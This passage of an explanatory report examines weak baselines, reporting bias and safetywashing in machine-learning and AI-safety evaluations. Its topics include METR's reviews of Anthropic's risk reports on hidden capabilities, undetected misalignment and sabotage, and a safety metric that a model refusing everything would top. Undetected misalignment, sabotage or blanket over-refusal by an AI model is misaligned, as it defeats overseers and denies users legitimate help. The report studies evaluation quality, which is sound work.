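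The correlations also need regular updating. Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA in 2021, but by 2024 its multiple-choice version had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. Chat training cannot fully explain this reversal, because the correlation was 0.70 for base models, which have no chat training. The change from written answers to multiple choice may explain part of it. The 2024 figures come from models that vary enormously in ability, so the correlations may be much weaker among the leading models of 2026.

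### Models that are safe because they are weak

Low capability can also make a model look safe. On WMDP, where knowing less about weapons counts as safer, the correlations between safety scores and capability ranged from −0.81 for chemistry to −0.88 for biology. Ren and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, since a more capable model will usually score worse. But a small model can still score well without any safety work.

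The same distinction matters when companies assess the risk from their own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment (pursuing goals the developers did not intend) is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

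This was a judgement rather than a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but made no redactions. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

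Limited capability is a reason for confidence only until a company trains a stronger model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a different risk, AI systems that automate AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

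## Why weak comparisons persist and what reforms have changed

Checking a safety score against general capability takes little more than a spreadsheet of published results, and a constant baseline often takes only arithmetic. Researchers still leave these checks out. Armstrong and colleagues warned about weak baselines in search research in 2009, and the rerun of intent-aware recommenders showed the same fault in papers from 2023 and 2024. Some researchers don't know which baseline to run, but many also stand to gain from a weak one.

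### How often the baseline is weak

The clearest measurement comes from physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. A standard solver divides space into a grid of cells and calculates the flow in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on a solver's output may produce an approximate answer much faster.

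McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of such a method with a standard solver, and 76 of them claimed that the new method was faster. Of those, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and 2 were unclear. McGreivy and Hakim generally gave a paper the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure whether it had followed one of their rules.

They judged each comparison by two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a solver on a 64 × 64 grid produces the training data, and a network learns to give a rougher answer 300 times as fast. On an 8 × 8 grid, the same solver has 64 times fewer cells and can usually take time steps about eight times as long, so it needs roughly 500 times less computing. If its answer is as accurate as the network's, the network is slower. Without this rule, simply running the same solver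 on a coarser grid could count as a speedup of hundreds of times.

The second rule is to compare with an efficient solver for the equation being solved. One paper used two-dimensional code as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. Three others reported a stronger baseline in the body than in the abstract.

Twenty-five papers broke the second rule, and the other 35 broke only the first. Choosing an efficient solver takes expertise that machine learning researchers may lack. But anyone who can run a solver can also run it on a coarser grid, which takes less compute. A lack of expertise or compute therefore can't easily explain most of the weak baselines.

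McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. These are five of the ten:

| Citations of the paper | Published claim | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 941 | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 429 | 40 to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| 101 | 2 to 3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |
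| 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

They mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes. Standard solvers are probably at their best on such problems, so the new methods might do better on harder ones. In the first row, a real gain remained even after a correction of more than a hundredfold. Across the review, papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains, so a very large claimed speedup was a warning sign.

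### Results that nobody reports

Weak baselines inflate the results that researchers publish. Reporting bias, the tendency to publish or emphasise favourable results, removes the results that would balance them. McGreivy and Hakim looked for this bias in a random sample of papers on solving equations with machine learning. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. Among the 82 papers in their main review, only four said the new method did worse than the standard solver.

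Their most ambitious test for selective reporting used physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly instead of copying a solver's output. Specialists know that these networks are much slower than standard solvers. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, papers on these networks would mention it about as often as other papers. But 61 of the 76 papers that claimed a win (80%) reported efficiency in the abstract, compared with 5 of 60 papers on physics-informed networks (8%).

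Part of that gap comes from how McGreivy and Hakim chose the samples. The first group included only papers that compared speed with a standard solver, while the second was a random sample without that requirement. The more informative figure is that 53 of the 60 papers on physics-informed networks did not report their efficiency relative to standard solvers. Some of those researchers may have cared about other properties of the networks. McGreivy and Hakim say their evidence suggests reporting bias but does not prove it.

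Even honest researchers can introduce reporting bias. A researcher who compares two equally good methods on six datasets with two metrics makes 12 comparisons. If each has an independent 5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, the chance of at least one such gain is 46%. The researcher may sincerely believe that the dataset with the gain is the one that matters. McGreivy and Hakim found papers that gave running times for only some equations, or highlighted only the equation on which the method did best.

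### What researchers gain from a weak rival

Conferences reward new methods more readily than checks on old ones. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, acknowledges in *MLRC 2026* that reproducibility studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) give examples in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. One researcher found that a paper on a new optimizer had used a badly tuned baseline, but reported this only on Twitter because they believed the field would not value a publication about it. A published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as the original.

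These are anecdotes, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and there are counterexamples. A 2021 paper that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning won an award. In recommendation, *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reports that a 2020 rerun of neural collaborative filtering had 365 citations by February 2026. Seven other papers from the first three years of the same conference track had between 9 and 120 citations. Refuting a famous method can evidently bring recognition, but most checks are of less famous methods.

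Researchers who propose a method usually also run the baseline it is compared with. They have a reason to keep tuning the new method until it wins, but little reason to keep tuning the baseline after it has lost. Readers can seldom detect this because most papers omit how the baselines were tuned. The best evidence that uneven tuning matters comes from the Netflix Prize and the public search rankings, where researchers could not weaken the methods they competed against and the results held up on other data.

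A good baseline can also require much expertise and computing time. McGreivy and Hakim say that even specialists with years of experience find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a given equation. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues needed 253 days of computing to compare recommenders. A researcher who puts in this effort may lose the paper's main result.

McGreivy and Hakim add that academic careers and well-paid industry jobs in their field depend on the presumption that machine learning will be useful for science. The claim is plausible, but they support it with argument rather than measurement.

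### Incentives in AI safety

AI safety has its own incentives for weak comparisons, though the evidence for them is mostly indirect. Developers often build some of the tests for their models, run them and publish the scores, and each step involves choices that could favour the company. xAI chose the benchmark and the threshold for its release criterion, and Google DeepMind reported a bias score that closely follows general capability. Neither case shows that the company wanted an easy test, and companies also have a reason to find failures before their customers do.

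A company that sells a safeguard has a commercial reason not to advertise a comparison that a general-purpose model wins. An AI safety centre, not a vendor, published the BELLS comparison. That is consistent with vendors withholding unfavourable results but doesn't prove it, because they may never have run such a comparison. Some vendors would now benefit from publishing one, since specialised detectors did better in the larger 2026 test.

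Critics also have something to gain, since a dramatic refutation attracts more attention than a modest correction. Schaeffer and colleagues, who cite several refutations of their own, would benefit from the conference track they propose. They describe one refutation that was wrong. It reported that a defence against adversarial examples was not robust, but the critics later found errors in their experiments and revised their claims. Other critics have exaggerated sound findings, as Janiak and colleagues did with the drop in one hallucination detector's score. Nobody has shown that incentives caused these errors, but the errors are still a good reason to check a critic's comparison as carefully as the original.

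### A track for reproducing recommenders

Said and Bellogín examined one of the longest-running reforms, the reproducibility track at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. The track opened in 2020, the year after RecSys published the first study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues. It accepted 2 papers in its first year, 22 in 2025, and 51 in total from 2020 to 2025.

At first, the track accepted only studies that repeated or extended other people's experiments. In 2023 the organisers also admitted datasets, software, evaluation methods and surveys, which accounts for much of the growth. By 2025, 13 of the 22 papers did not focus on reproducing earlier work. Said and Bellogín identified 17 papers across all six years that reproduced a single earlier study, only two of them from 2025. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the track to reproductions and resources such as datasets, and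 required reproductions to produce new findings.

Said and Bellogín credit this work with better documentation and transparency, but they found little change in methods. The papers relied on the same few datasets as other recommender research. Of the 50 papers about recommenders, 29 did not report how they split their data. Eleven used random splits, which can let a system train on choices that users made after the ones it has to predict. Said and Bellogín suggest that reproduction may discourage better methods, because a study has to match the original setup to test the original result.

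The track looks more successful if the aim is to expose illusory gains. Reproductions changed the list of competing algorithms more often than they changed anything else, and many added baselines. The study of BPR, for instance, dropped four of the original paper's algorithms and added ten. Recommending the most popular items was one of the six methods that appeared at least ten times. Testing on a dataset that everyone uses can still show that a new method performs worse than an old one.

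The survey covers only this track, so it cannot show whether researchers elsewhere now tune their baselines. The faults in recent intent-aware recommenders suggest that many do not.

### Checklists and shared code

Researchers use reproducibility checklists to disclose how they ran their experiments. This makes uneven tuning easier to notice but doesn't prevent it, since a researcher can truthfully report 50 tuning trials for a new method and one for the baseline.

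Other checklists apply to benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with simple baselines. Under it, designers should report how a trivial agent scores, such as one that does nothing. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, it reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%. That result is useful, but it covers one benchmark and comes from the checklist's own designers.

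Shared evaluation code makes baselines easier to run. Said and Bellogín found 24 software frameworks in the papers they surveyed. But different default settings can produce substantially different scores, even within one framework. Shared code can also spread a weak baseline to everyone who downloads it, as some open-source versions of BPR did.

### Cheaper reruns

Coding agents may reduce the work needed to check published claims. In July and August 2026, 1,221 people used agents to test claims from papers accepted at ICML, another large machine learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes the results for 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

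Not all of the remaining 88% failed. Some papers lacked the necessary materials, some tests ran only on a small scale, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. But the exercise was cheap. The organisers offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants to apply, according to their page, *Reproducing ICML 2026*. That is at most $15,000, or about $7 per paper, not counting what participants spent themselves.

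Reproducing a claim does not test whether the comparison was fair. The published scores on MovieLens could probably have been reproduced even though their baselines were poorly set up. Agents would be more useful against illusory gains if participants also had them search for the baseline's best settings, tedious work that researchers often skip.

### Has any conference adopted a refutations track?

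Schaeffer and colleagues want the major conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive and whether it concerns an important claim. The criticised researchers could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name because a result can be reproducible while the conclusion is misleading, and many illusory gains fit that description.

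One objection to a special track is that the main conference tracks already accept important refutations, such as the award-winning one on reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of work they don't know. One researcher submitted a critique to a journal that invites reproducibility studies and still had to argue forcefully to get it accepted. Another concern is that a special track would attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed review criteria might limit these, but only a trial could show how well they work.

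NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track. It has not created a track with that name, but two changes it made in 2026 serve some of the same purposes. It renamed its track for datasets and benchmarks the Evaluations and Datasets Track, and explicitly invited audits, critical analyses and negative results. A submission to that track "need not 'beat a baseline'". NeurIPS also made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track.

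The NeurIPS *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the second change as an experiment. A separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, must accept each paper first, and the papers do not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. They must also concern work published since 2025, so a new critique of the original TruthfulQA would not qualify. As announced, neither change links a critique to the paper it criticises or gives that paper's authors a formal right of reply. The first conference with both tracks runs from 6 to 13 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the tracks will affect how researchers choose baselines.

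These tracks mostly deal with weak comparisons after publication. McGreivy and Hakim also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers assess a plan before the experiments begin and the journal or conference promises to publish the results whatever they are. The plan could specify the baseline and both search budgets. The researcher would then have much less reason to hope that the baseline does badly. McGreivy and Hakim would also let reviewers reject a paper for an unfair comparison, but not for failing to beat the baseline.

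### What safety reviews and audits ask for

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and made ten recommendations. Three concern the range of risks a benchmark covers, three concern the likelihood and severity of harm, and four concern whether scores correspond to anything outside the test. The review found gaps in all three areas. For example, 81% of the benchmarks tested only risks that their designers had defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates.

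None of the ten recommendations or the 37 items in the accompanying checklist requires a simple baseline. The closest item is to compare the risks a benchmark covers with those in earlier benchmarks. A designer could therefore satisfy the whole checklist without finding out whether a word-counting classifier can predict the labels or whether an agent that does nothing passes.

One of the recommended calculations shows why this matters. Yu and colleagues propose weighting a model's failures by how often people make each kind of request:

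calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests, which made up 0.14% of the requests in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the 4.9% it did not refuse by that 0.14% gives about 7 in 100,000. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of the collection, so the same formula gives about 9 in 1,000. (The published table lists 1.2 in 1,000, which does not follow from the formula.) The weighting is useful because it shows that the second kind of failure would be over 100 times as common as the first. But a model that refuses every request would score zero, the best possible result, so the formula needs to be paired with a measure of over-refusal.

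Even the current checklist is hard to meet. Yu and colleagues applied it to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. AIR 2024 fully met 7 of the 37 items, partly met 15 and did not meet the other 15. Requiring benchmarks to report the scores of constant policies would add little work.

Outside auditors could also run such checks. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, they agreed that by the end of the year each company would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for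 missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

These deadlines cover appointments, standards and oversight, but none requires a baseline. Unless the January standards add that requirement, whether an auditor tests a company's scores against a simple baseline will depend on the auditor and the contract. The companies hire the auditors, which could discourage awkward questions, though that is conjecture until there are audits to examine. To start, an auditor would need only the test items and the scoring rule to calculate the score of a model that refuses everything, and to train a classifier without using the company's model.
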